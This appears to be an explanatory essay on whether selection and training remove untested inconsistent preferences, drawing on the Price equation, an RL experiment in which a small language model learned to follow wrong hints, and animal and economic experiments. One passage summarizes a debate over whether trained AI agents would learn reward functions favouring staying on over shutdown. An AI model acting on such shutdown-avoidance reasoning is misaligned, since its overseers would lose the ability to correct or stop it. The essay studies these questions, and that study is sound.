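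The constraints are the same whatever the final numbers are worth, so an observer can find a violation without knowing the player's goal. A wrong entry does harm only when the player's route reaches it, so selection doesn't penalize an incoherence it never tests. Whether training repairs the incoherence depends on the method. Suppose the stored value for 70 on turn 6 is 99, but the correct value is 60. A method that adjusts only the entries on routes the player has taken may never reach this one, but a method that enforces the constraints corrects it and then every earlier entry that relied on it, including entries for positions the player has never been in.

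Wentworth's account applies to goals about final outcomes. If the player can also care about what happens along the way, any set of stored values fits some goal, which is close to Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes something. A reader of the essay adds that every way of acting is coherent in a world where paths split and never rejoin, because there are never two routes to the same place to compare.

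### The Price equation

Shared storage is one way a scored choice can affect an unscored one. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection, measures this effect regardless of its cause.

Imagine 100 trading programs. Forty of them prefer H to C, which conflicts with the ranking of their neighbouring goods, and training never tests that pair. It tests only G against H, which 60 programs get right. Selection multiplies the number of programs that are right by 1.5 and the number that are wrong by 0.25:

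| G against H | C against H | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Prefers C | 52 | 78 |
| Right | Prefers H | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Prefers C | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Prefers H | 32 | 8 |

The share of programs that prefer H to C has fallen from 40% to 20%. Selection never tested that preference, but most of the programs that had it also got the tested pair wrong, perhaps because they scored H too high.

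To get the general formula, let p be a program's share of the population. Let z be its trait, here 1 if it prefers H to C and 0 otherwise. Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies its share. The shares must still add up to one afterwards, so the average of w is 1. Copying may also alter the trait, by an amount Δz. The average trait was Σpz before selection, and it is Σpw(z + Δz) after it. The change is therefore

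Σpw(z + Δz) − Σpz = (Σpwz − Σpz) + ΣpwΔz.

Because the average of w is 1, the part in brackets is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. That is the definition of the covariance of w and z, so

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + average of wΔz.

In the example, the covariance is (8 × 1.5 + 32 × 0.25)/100 − 0.4 = −0.2, which matches the fall from 40% to 20%. If copying errors also made 5 of the remaining 20 programs switch to C, the second term would be −0.05 and the total change −0.25. Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes transmission as a label for everything that doesn't come from changes in frequency.

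Selection can also leave the preference as common as before or make it more common. If 24 of the 60 successful programs and 16 of the 40 unsuccessful ones prefer H to C, the preference is equally common in both groups, and its share stays at 40%. If the numbers are 32 and 8, its share rises to 50%. So an unscored incoherence can disappear, persist or spread, depending on whether it is less common, equally common or more common among programs that succeed on the scored choices than among those that fail.

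### Training that taught a model to follow wrong hints

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the equation to reinforcement learning. A single network has no population of programs, so they treat its possible answers as the population. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor w. They use "hitchhiking" to mean a change in a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target.

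The experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, such as (36 + 22) × 6. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer. Most versions of the training included a hint in the question, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version, and one version had no hints. Each version had three training runs of 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times.

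A single answer can't show whether a model prefers to follow hints, because it might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Soubki and colleagues therefore asked 512 new questions twice each, with a different wrong hint each time, and measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, and changed their answers when the hint changed. The effect was near zero by the end for models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The Price equation accounted for the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale where 0 means hints have no effect and 1 means the model always copies them.

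Training rewarded only correct arithmetic, but the model learned to give different answers to the same sum depending on the hint. Guessing among four answers succeeds 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sum does better by following a hint that is right half the time. Following hints therefore raised the reward on average, even though the reward rule didn't refer to them. In the 50% version, about half the hints during training were wrong, and following those earned no reward. The experiment shows that a habit that raises reward overall can spread together with the errors it causes. It is less clear whether those errors are incoherent, because a person who can't do the sum and trusts advice would also change their answer with the advice.

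The evidence for removal comes from simpler settings. Soubki and colleagues simulated a learner choosing among 16 possible answers to each of 512 questions, and gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait's frequency fell when it was more common among poor answers and rose when it was more common among good ones. They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve word problems. Features initially associated with wrong answers generally weakened, and those initially associated with right answers generally strengthened.

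When training could also change the part of the network that produced the features, selection and transmission sometimes had opposite effects. Over the first three updates of one run, selection strengthened one feature by about 0.10 while transmission weakened it by about 0.15. The overall fall of about 0.05 doesn't show that selection favoured the feature. The equation can separate these effects after an update but can't predict them, because calculating w requires the updated model.

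### Costs too small to select against

Even a penalty that applies in training may be too small to matter. In a finite population, some individuals have more or fewer offspring by luck, and the smaller the population, the more this luck changes how common a trait is. The essay *Fruit of Preterition* gives the usual rule of thumb that if a trait changes average reproductive success by a fraction s, selection reliably acts on it only when the size of s, ignoring its sign, times the effective population size is at least about 1. The effective population size is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random variation.

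Suppose an animal species has a circular preference among three foods. An individual that meets all three together wastes time and has 2% fewer offspring, but only one in 10,000 ever does. The average reduction in offspring, s, is therefore 0.02/10,000, or two in a million. Multiplying s by an effective population of 10,000 gives 0.02, fifty times below the limit of 1. The species would need an effective population of 500,000 to reach that limit. If one individual in ten met the three foods together, s would be 0.002 and the product would be 20 in the population of 10,000. A circular preference that is rarely tested is still a penalized incoherence by definition, but in the smaller population it can persist much as an untested one would.

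Small losses can add up when they have a common cause. If one faulty habit produces 1,000 rare circles of this kind, a mutation that corrects it avoids a total loss of about 0.002, which is enough for selection to act on even in the smaller population. If the circles instead come from 1,000 separate faults, each fault needs its own mutation, and each mutation avoids too small a loss for selection to act on. An agent that relies on a few shared scores is therefore easier to correct than one with a large table. *Fruit of Preterition* suggests, more speculatively, that a similar advantage may explain why many chemical pathways in cells run through one central process.

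The essay also considers conflicts that selection favours at one level and cannot remove at another. Suppose a gene has an advantage s over other genes but reduces the organism's fitness by the same amount. In a toy model with effective population sizes of a million for genes and 10,000 for organisms, the gene can spread if s is above one in a million, and selection between organisms is too weak to stop it if s is below one in 10,000. Between those values, the organism's parts can keep working against each other.

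For neural networks, which have no population size in this sense, the number of training examples sets a comparable limit. Each run in the hint experiment used 1,600 questions. A conflict that arises in one question in 10,000 would have about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in such a run. In a run of a million questions, it would appear about 100 times. Training might then correct it if its effect on the reward stood out from the other variation between questions.

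### What decides the choices that training leaves open

An agent can be coherent even where training doesn't penalize incoherence. Only one in 69 billion ways of filling in the table of ten goods is transitive, but this makes a transitive agent improbable only if every way is about equally likely. A learner's inductive bias can make one of them far more likely than the rest.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes an assumption of this sort in Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's argument about whether AI agents would let people shut them down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training, so training implies nothing about how the agent would act in a situation it never encountered. For any reward function that favours shutting down in such a situation, they construct another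 by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training just as well and, if the agent cares enough about the future, favours staying on. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

Thorstad replies that real networks learn general features of situations, such as what snakes are and what theft is, and apply them to new cases. On the argument Thorstad is answering, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone.

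This is a good objection to counting reward functions, and equally to counting tables. But the new choices may still be incoherent. An agent might apply what it learned at the harbour to every new harbour, and what it learned in town to every new town. It would then generalize well within each kind of place but still have two conflicting rankings.

AI safety researchers combine selection and inductive bias in the behavioral selection model. In this model, an AI system contains many patterns of thought, each of which influences its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence when the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. Some patterns also arise more easily than others, for instance because they are simpler, faster, or closer to what the system learned earlier from human text. The combination works roughly like Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior probability.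 When several patterns earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the prior.

A system may earn full reward with one general motive or with a patchwork of motives that each apply in one context. The patchwork does worse whenever training introduces a kind of task it has no motive for, and a full table of preferences takes more storage than a ranking, so a wider range of tests may favour the general solution. The model is limited because training often stops well short of the highest possible reward, and because habits learned early can determine which actions the system ever tries.

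Experiments on rankings show this bias, because the reward doesn't depend on how the network ranks items that are far apart in the order. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained very small transformers only on the neighbouring pairs of 10, 15 or 20 items. The networks learned those pairs almost at once. Later they also began to rank distant pairs correctly, as their internal representations of the items lined up in order. This happened only with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every step.

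Singh proves that if the network compares items by a score, the smallest representations that keep neighbours a fixed distance apart lie along one line. For ten goods and a gap of 1, the scores run from 4.5 down to −4.5. The proof explains why the line is so neat, but it assumes that the network uses scores. The order also didn't last with further training. The networks got worse again at the distant pairs, although they had long since mastered the neighbouring ones. A preference for small parameters doesn't always help, either. When Cheng and Lippl strengthened a similar pressure in a language model that had learned a ranking with a loop, the model eventually became systematically wrong about an untrained pair across the loop.

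People who learn only how neighbouring items in a ranking compare commonly infer how distant items compare too. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* describes a family of theories in which they do so by learning a value for each item. Whether neural networks do the same can depend on where they store the ranking. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on neighbouring pairs of seven images. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the network stored it in its parameters and ranked distant pairs correctly more often than chance. When every problem came with a new ranking in its context, the network learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer, and it did no better than chance on distant pairs unless they included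 the first or last item. But a network first trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers could rank distant pairs from a new context, although training had never rewarded it for a choice between distant items.

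## What inconsistencies did natural selection leave in animals and people?

Natural selection has scored behaviour for far longer than any AI training run, and biologists have reported many animal choices that look incoherent. Even slime moulds, which have no nervous system, sometimes choose an option more often after a researcher adds a third one, according to Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. But an odd choice in a laboratory doesn't by itself show that selection overlooked something. Suppose a bird prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It might do so for any of these reasons:

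- Its rule for choosing worked well where its species evolved, and goes wrong in the laboratory because the laboratory is different.
- Its choices are the best ones available where its species evolved, and the observer has misjudged what it gains from them.
- Its choices do cost it something, but too little for selection to act on, or no mutation is available that would correct them without damaging something else.

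If the circular choices are the best policy in the animal's usual environment, selection has nothing to correct, and they are not evidence that incoherence persists. A rule that fails only in a new environment does support that claim, and so does an incoherence that does too little harm to matter. Biological limits on the animal also support the claim, but they go a bit further than it requires, since they could preserve even a harmful incoherence.

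### Rules that tie at home and differ in the laboratory

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that several rules may all perform well in the environment where they evolved but perform very differently from one another in a new one. Their example is the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961. It describes how many animals divide their responses among options in proportion to the reward they have got from each. Their choices stabilize when every option they still use yields the same average reward per response. Herrnstein notes in *Rational Choice Theory* that this behaviour maximizes reward in some environments but not in others.

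If one key rewards a pigeon on 3% of pecks and another on 2%, the returns never become equal, so a matching pigeon ends up pecking only the better key, which also maximizes its reward. Prelec (1982) describes a miniature experiment in which matching and maximizing lead to different choices. His figures fit a key A that gives a reward with a 3% chance on every peck, and a key B on which a reward appears with a 2% chance per trial and then stays until the animal collects it. The longer the animal leaves B alone, the more likely its next peck there is to be rewarded.

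The best plan is to peck A twelve times and then B once, and repeat. By the time the animal pecks B, that key has a 23% chance of holding a reward, and the animal gets 4.55 rewards per 100 trials. An animal that always pecks the key with the better chance at that moment alternates between the two and gets 3.48. A matching animal pecks B so often that a peck at B is no more likely to be rewarded than a peck at A. Since a peck at A always has a 3% chance of reward, the matching animal gets 3 rewards per 100 trials, about a third fewer than it could.

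Matching may do an animal no harm in the wild. Suppose two people are throwing bread to 30 ducks, one at 20 pieces a minute and the other at 10. If 20 ducks gather around the faster thrower and 10 around the slower one, each duck gets a piece a minute and none would gain by moving. A duck that drifts towards wherever it has been eating better does as well here as one that calculates. *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) describes simulations by Seth in which simple rules that work well for competing foragers also make each forager obey the matching law.

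The matching animal's rule fails off-distribution, but it is a poor example of incoherence because the animal's preferences aren't circular. The animal loses food because it doesn't account for how its own pecks make key B worse, which is closer to a mistake about how the keys work.

Starlings will give up food for information they can't use. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings chose between options that gave food after a delay with different probabilities. If the birds learned right after choosing an option whether food was coming, they strongly preferred that option, even though it gave food less often. They didn't show this preference when they learned just before the outcome.

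Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the preference would benefit the birds if they could act on the news, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase. Suppose a hawk catches lizards on 20% of its chases and mice on 50%, and a full chase takes ten minutes. After one minute of chasing a lizard, it can tell whether it will succeed, and it gives up if it won't. An average lizard chase then takes 2.8 minutes, so the hawk catches about 4.3 lizards an hour, against 3 mice. If it has to wait out the full ten minutes regardless, it catches only 1.2 lizards an hour and would do better hunting mice. The starlings also had to wait, whatever they learned. If food is all they want, they did worse by their own standards, although it's hard to rule out that a starling likes to know.

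### A circular preference that pays

Some violations of transitivity may not be errors. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal can make circular choices while getting as much food as possible over the long run. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this requires only that the options present now carry some information about the options in the near future, and that at least one of them takes a different amount of time to handle.

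The published model works with the chances that each food will appear or disappear. A simpler case with fixed times shows why the circle arises. Suppose an animal finds 1 unit of energy a minute in its ordinary foraging, and sometimes comes across two of these three foods together:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Stays available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 6 units | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
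| C | 18 units | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Once it has started on a food, it can finish it. Its best choices are as follows:

- **A or B:** If it eats A first, B is still there afterwards, and it gets 16 units in six minutes. If it eats B first, A disappears, and it gets 6 units plus four minutes of ordinary foraging, or 10. It should take A.
- **B or C:** If it eats B first, C is still there, and it gets 24 units in eight minutes. If it eats C first, B disappears, and it gets 20. It should take B.
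- **A or C:** Whichever it eats, the other disappears. C gives 18 units in six minutes, and A followed by ordinary foraging gives 12. It should take C.

So the animal takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no other set of choices would feed it better. These choices are coherent once we describe the outcomes properly, because the choice between B and C is really between "B and then C" and "C alone". The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* makes much the same point about the published model, that the violations are only apparent because which options are present is itself information.

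Now suppose an experimenter offers the same pairs but removes whatever the animal leaves. Taking B over C then yields 10 units in six minutes instead of 18. If the animal keeps its old rule, its preferences become truly circular, and someone could money-pump it. Selection favoured each of the three choices, and they conflict only when the unchosen food is no longer available. This makes the model awkward for anyone who wants to use it to support just one side, because it explains away a supposed incoherence in wild animals but predicts a real one in the same animals in a laboratory.

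An older version of the argument relies on hunger. A well-fed animal should avoid a dangerous place with plenty of food, but if that place will still be there tomorrow, the animal can go there later if it is close to starving. Without that fallback, it may have to build up reserves now and accept risks it would otherwise refuse. As Fawcett and colleagues explain, an option the animal doesn't choose can therefore change the value of the others.

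These models show that evolution could produce circular choices in this way. To establish whether it did so in a particular species, we would need to know how long foods lasted in that species' natural habitat.

### Expecting the world to persist

Fawcett and colleagues extend the idea to other apparent biases. They argue that conditions in nature vary but tend to persist for a while, so the recent past helps predict the near future. Many laboratory experiments deliberately remove that connection, but animals still behave as if it were there.

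Honeybees abandon a feeder more readily if its sugar solution has dropped from 50% to 20% than if it was 20% all along. Economists would normally expect only the current concentration to matter, but a bee that has recently fed on better flowers has some reason to expect to find them again. Researchers have also found such contrast effects in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that these biases should be strongest in species whose food supply fluctuates most, which gives researchers a way to test the explanation. They also warn that finding one possible benefit doesn't rule out other explanations.

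They similarly explain the "hot hand" belief, people's tendency to think that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Food usually comes in clumps, so a forager that has found one ripe berry benefits from expecting another nearby, and people may carry this expectation over to events that are independent of each other. The basketball example is now weaker evidence, because the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a bias in the classic analysis of the shots. If someone tosses a fair coin three times and calculates the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head, the average over all sequences that contain such a toss is 5/12, not 1/2. An analyst who expects 1/2 can therefore miss a real streak.

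A mistaken belief in streaks is false but not incoherent by itself. A roulette player would be incoherent if he agreed that the spins are independent and still thought that a win makes another win more likely. The idea that people expect everything to come in clumps also doesn't easily explain the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. People who expected clumps should expect more heads.

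The closest animal parallel to the coffee program with two prices is state-dependent valuation. In experiments, birds, insects and fish learned about one food source while hungry and another while better fed. When later offered both, they chose the one they had learned about while hungry, even if the other was equally profitable or, in some experiments, more profitable. They had learned each value in a different condition, and the values conflicted only when both foods were available at once. Evolutionary simulations suggest why this way of valuing food could have spread. Where rich and poor periods alternate slowly, hunger is a sign of a poor period, when choosing well matters most for survival. But in the experiments, the animals' hunger during training had nothing to do with which food was better.

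### Hunger, small stakes and limited machinery

Researchers have to train animals because animals can't read instructions, and training can change the animal. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) asked whether this explained some reported violations of rationality. They gave starlings a choice between more food after a longer wait and less food after a shorter one. Both options offered 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. They then added a third option as a decoy, which offered only 0.25 units per second and had either a fairly large amount of food or a fairly short wait.

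If a bird's preferences are coherent, they shouldn't depend on which inferior option, or decoy, is present. But every trial included a 60-second pause, so the birds ate more over a session with the large decoy than with the quick one. Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate this difference in intake. The birds preferred the larger amount more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.01). In six birds whose intake varied with the decoy, the decoys seemed to shift preferences the same way, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). In six others, whose intake was evened out with extra food, the decoys had no significant effect on preferences (p = 0.68).

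Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the decoy itself, but the result is a serious reason for caution about earlier reports. Someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and then coffee to lamb has become less hungry.

An experiment on capuchin monkeys gives a more mixed picture. D’Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchins either a piece of a favourite food or the same piece together with a less preferred food. They varied how much the monkey liked the extra food and how long it waited for the next trial. Each monkey made about 60 of these choices in each condition. As a group, the capuchins preferred the larger option every time, but some individuals showed no clear preference:

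| Extra food | 10 seconds between trials | 30 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey liked it somewhat less than the favourite | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Monkey liked it much less than the favourite | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

A monkey that is indifferent to an extra piece of food is giving something up if that piece is worth anything. Eating a less appealing piece takes time that the monkey could spend getting the next good one. This may explain part of the indifference, but five monkeys were still indifferent when they had plenty of time. A monkey with a slight preference for the larger option could also look indifferent over 60 choices.

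The capuchins weren't short of food, which may be important. Pigeons sometimes prefer a single good item to the same item plus a poor one, but D'Onofrio and colleagues report that they did so only when researchers hadn't restricted their food. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys made some circular choices among foods when they were full, and chose more consistently when hungry. Some of the circles may have been noise, because one monkey met most pairs only twice. These results suggest that animals can often be consistent about food and are less so when little depends on it. That roughly fits the weak reading, that selection removes the more harmful incoherences first. But we would also expect these results if hungry animals simply care more about the differences between foods.

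The roundworm *C. elegans* may be inconsistent because of how its nervous system works. When researchers offered worms two attractive smells and a neutral liquid, about twice as many went to one smell as to the other. When a third smell replaced the neutral liquid, only about 10% of worms went to it, but the preference between the original two reversed, again by about two to one. The worms also preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces these reversals to single sensory neurons, in which one smell changes the response to another. With so few neurons, a worm may have no easy way to keep the smells apart. But we don't know how often wild worms meet such mixtures, so we can't tell whether selection failed to remove a harmful fault or whether the fault did too little harm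 to be selected against.

### Where animals choose consistently

Other experiments found hardly any inconsistency. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) kept mice in cages with four water dispensers. In one part of the experiment, the dispensers gave different volumes, from 22 microlitres down to 6 or nothing. In another, they differed in the chance of giving a drop, from 80% down to 20% or zero. The 15 mice in the main experiment chose between all the pairs and also among sets of three. Their choices were transitive, and adding an inferior dispenser didn't change their preference between the other two.

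But each comparison involved only one quantity. Rivalan and colleagues observe that, with one exception, researchers had found violations only where options differed in more than one respect, such as delay and probability. An animal can rank options on a single quantity, but to trade off volume against probability it must weigh the two, and the weights may change from one comparison to another. The mice responded more strongly to differences in probability than to differences in volume worth the same amount of water. A test that traded one against the other might have revealed violations.

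Some evidence suggests that starlings also keep a separate value for each option. In *Choosing fast and simply*, starlings learned about six food sources, which they met either alone or in pairs. If a bird compares options when it chooses, choosing should take extra time. If each option triggers its own response and the bird acts on whichever comes first, it should pick a source from a pair faster than it accepts the same source alone. The experiment supported the second explanation, which suggests that starlings are more like the agent with one score for each good than the agent with a table of pairs.

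Fruit flies made the most consistent choices. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) tested males' choices between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 possible pairings. The males' preferences were transitive in 95% of the 120 possible sets of three lines, compared with about 75% expected from random choice. A repeat of the experiment also gave 95%, and males from an unrelated strain reached 99%. Males tested in the dark were just as consistent.

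Arbuthnott and colleagues tested each male only once, so the ranking describes the population, not any single fly. It also partly reflects which females were willing to mate. The males tended to mate with the females that produced the most offspring, although this correlation is significant only when one very fertile but unpopular line is excluded. A fly's choice of mate affects its number of offspring about as directly as anything it does, and wild flies presumably make such choices often. Both sides of the dispute would therefore expect consistency here, so the experiment can't show which is right.

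### Evolving a bad habit in a simulation

None of these researchers could list the situations that selection had scored in the animal's ancestors. In a simulation they can. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, used one to explain a habit called probability matching. Suppose a light flashes on the left two-thirds of the time and on the right one-third, in random order, and people earn a reward for each correct prediction. They should always say left, which is correct 67% of the time. Most adults instead say left about two-thirds of the time, so they are correct on (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the trials, or 56%. Rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish tend to stick with the more frequent side and do better. (This habit isn't the matching law, which would also lead an animal to the better side here.)

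Feher da Silva and Baldo evolved populations of 100 simulated animals for 1,000 generations. Each animal had a small neural network with four or eight hidden units and scored a point whenever it predicted the next digit of a repeating string, such as 101101101. The strings were between 3 and 729 digits long, and two-thirds of the digits in each were ones. Animals that faced short strings learned them and predicted almost perfectly. Animals that faced strings too long for their networks ended up always predicting 1.

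Feher da Silva and Baldo then shuffled the digits. The animals that had never learned their string kept predicting 1 and were right about 67% of the time. Those that had learned a string kept producing patterns, and their accuracy fell to about 56%. Random sequences had played no part in selection, so nothing had discouraged this habit. Looking for patterns would often be worthwhile anyway. Compared with always predicting 1, finding a pattern raises accuracy by 33 percentage points and searching in vain lowers it by 11, so searching raises average accuracy as long as more than a quarter of sequences have a pattern that the animal can learn.

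This is the clearest evidence here that a rule can evolve without penalty and then fail in a new setting. But each population saw only one string, so we can't infer much from it about the effects of varied experience. And a simulated animal that looks for a pattern where there is none isn't obviously incoherent, since none of its preferences conflict.

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo have a rival explanation, which *To maximize or randomize?* summarizes, in which probability matching is a good policy and not a side effect. Imagine a lineage of birds that nest either in a valley or on a hill. In two years out of three, on average, valley nests produce three young per bird and hill nests none, and in the remaining years it's the reverse. All the birds in a place share the same luck. A lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first bad year. If a share f nests in the valley, the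 lineage multiplies by 3f in a good valley year and by 3(1 − f) in a bad one. Over two good years and one bad year it therefore grows by

3f × 3f × 3(1 − f) = 27f²(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 2/3, where the lineage quadruples. The birds match the probabilities, and although an individual would improve its expected number of young by always choosing the valley, the lineage would not last.

On this account, people match in the laboratory because their ancestors faced risks that hit everyone at once. The account doesn't explain why rats and fish, which must have faced such risks too, mostly don't match. We can't tell from people's predictions alone whether matching was useful in itself or was a side effect of a talent for finding patterns.

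### What human mismatch shows

The best-known examples of evolutionary mismatch in people concern goals. *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep* mentions the taste for sugar and the lack of any craving for fibre in people who need it. Neither involves a conflict between a person's own preferences.

A few human examples do concern consistency. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read about a politically active woman called Linda thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, argues that our ancestors dealt with counts of cases rather than probabilities of single events, and fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. If he is right, this may be an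 incoherence that selection didn't penalize. The Allais choices might be another, although nobody knows how often our ancestors faced anything similar.

The evidence for such explanations is weaker than for the starlings or the simulated animals. Researchers can't rerun human evolution with different gambles, and people also learn habits of reasoning from one another, so an inconsistent answer may have a cultural origin. Human mismatch shows at most that selection can leave some inconsistency in place. Researchers can only guess how much of it went untested and how much reduced fitness but was difficult to remove.

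### Does evolution guarantee rationality?

Philosophers have argued over whether we should expect evolution to produce mostly rational people and animals. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), pointed out that we predict what people and animals will do by assuming that they believe and want roughly what they ought to in their situation. He thought evolution made this assumption reasonable, because creatures with badly confused beliefs would tend to die early. Stephen Stich replied, most fully in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), that evolution doesn't guarantee this. Selection can act only on the variants that happen to arise, and poor variants can survive by chance. Even a well-adapted animal may hold many false beliefs. An animal that avoids every food that once preceded an illness will be wrong about a lot of harmless food, but missing a meal is far less harmful than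 being poisoned.

Stich's food example concerns truth rather than coherence, since an overcautious animal can still be consistent, but his more general point also holds for coherence. The worms and the simulated pattern-seekers are hard to reconcile with any guarantee that evolved creatures choose well in every setting. The mice and flies fit Dennett's milder claim that assuming rationality usually gives good predictions. Even if selection didn't favour consistency for its own sake, people might reason consistently because they use abilities that evolved for planning or for understanding one another.

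Dennett's second argument doesn't depend on how well selection works. He thought that if a creature's behaviour were inconsistent enough, we would no longer have grounds for saying that it believed or wanted anything, and would have to explain its behaviour by its wiring. This may well limit how incoherent an agent can be overall, but it doesn't rule out a single conflict in an otherwise orderly animal. A starling still plainly wants food even if it picks the poorer of two feeders because it was hungry when it found that one.

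## When people learn consistency in a market, do they keep it elsewhere?

Economists can approximate selection in people in an afternoon and choose which inconsistency to penalize, which nobody could do with a starling's ancestors. They set up one kind of task in which the inconsistency loses people money, then look for it in another in which it doesn't. On the strong reading, untested incoherences disappear only by chance, so people should stay as inconsistent as before in the second task.

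### A choice and a price that disagree

Most of these experiments use preference reversal, which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported in 1968. A person shows it by choosing one gamble over another while putting a higher price on the one they rejected. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, gave 175 students at the University of East Anglia these two bets:

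- **The safer bet:** an 81% chance of £4, otherwise nothing. It pays £3.24 on average.
- **The long shot:** a 19% chance of £18, otherwise nothing. It pays £3.42 on average.

When choosing between the two bets, 76 students took the safer one. But 49 of those 76 had asked a higher price for the long shot when they first had to sell each bet. Only 10 of the 99 who chose the long shot showed the opposite conflict, having asked more for the safer bet. Careless answers could produce some conflicts of both kinds, but would not easily produce such a large difference between them.

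Suppose a student prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but says the safer bet is worth £3 to her and the long shot £5. If she acts on these answers, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for £5, swap it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for £3. She ends up with no bet and £2 less, and going by her answers, she would accept the same trades again.

This money pump assumes that she would also buy at the price she named, but people usually ask more for a bet they own than they would pay to get it. In the first round of Loomes and colleagues' experiment, the average asking prices were £5.39 for the long shot and £3.49 for the safer bet, a difference of £1.90. But students offered an average of only £3.93 to buy the long shot. Someone who preferred the safer bet and traded at these average buying and asking prices would lose 44p per cycle, less than a quarter of the £1.90 she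 would lose if she also bought at her asking price.

People's choices and prices may disagree because they price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down too little for the chance of not winning it. Someone who goes nine-tenths of the way from the prize to the average payout prices the long shot at £4.88 and the safer bet at £3.32. A straight choice doesn't require naming a sum of money, so it may not trigger this habit. If so, the student has something like a conditional policy, with one procedure for choosing and another for pricing.

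### What people do after losing money

In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tried a money pump on people. According to Loomes and colleagues, Chu and Chu forced participants whose answers conflicted to make the losing trades. When participants met the same bets again, they soon gave answers that no one could exploit, and they also did better on new pairs of bets. The penalty still applied to the new pairs, so this shows that people can apply a lesson to new examples of a task, but not that they stay consistent when inconsistency isn't penalized.

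Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, had participants answer questions in two settings. The first had market-like discipline, so conflicting answers cost participants money. The second had no such discipline. Some of its questions were purely hypothetical, and some concerned lotteries over experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants became more consistent in the second setting too, which the paper calls a rationality spillover.

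This result is hard to reconcile with the strong reading. Penalizing inconsistency in money bets also made participants' answers about an imaginary bear more consistent, even though they couldn't lose money by giving conflicting answers about the bear. But both tasks involved choosing between lotteries and valuing them, so participants didn't have to transfer consistency to something as different as friendships.

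It is less clear that the penalty itself made people consistent. In a follow-up, *Rationality Crossovers* (2007), Cherry and Shogren taught some participants about money pumps using made-up examples and took no money from them. According to Loomes and colleagues, the same effects appeared. So people may have become consistent because they understood what was wrong with their answers, and losing money was just one way to reach that understanding. The experiments therefore show that a correction can spread in a learner that understands it. They are weaker evidence about processes like natural selection, which work only through scores and can't explain a mistake to the learner.

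### General consistency or lower prices?

Participants in the 2003 experiment stopped reversing their preferences because they lowered their stated prices, mainly for the long shot. They may have learned to make their choices and prices agree, or they may have learned something much narrower, such as "don't ask so much for a long shot".

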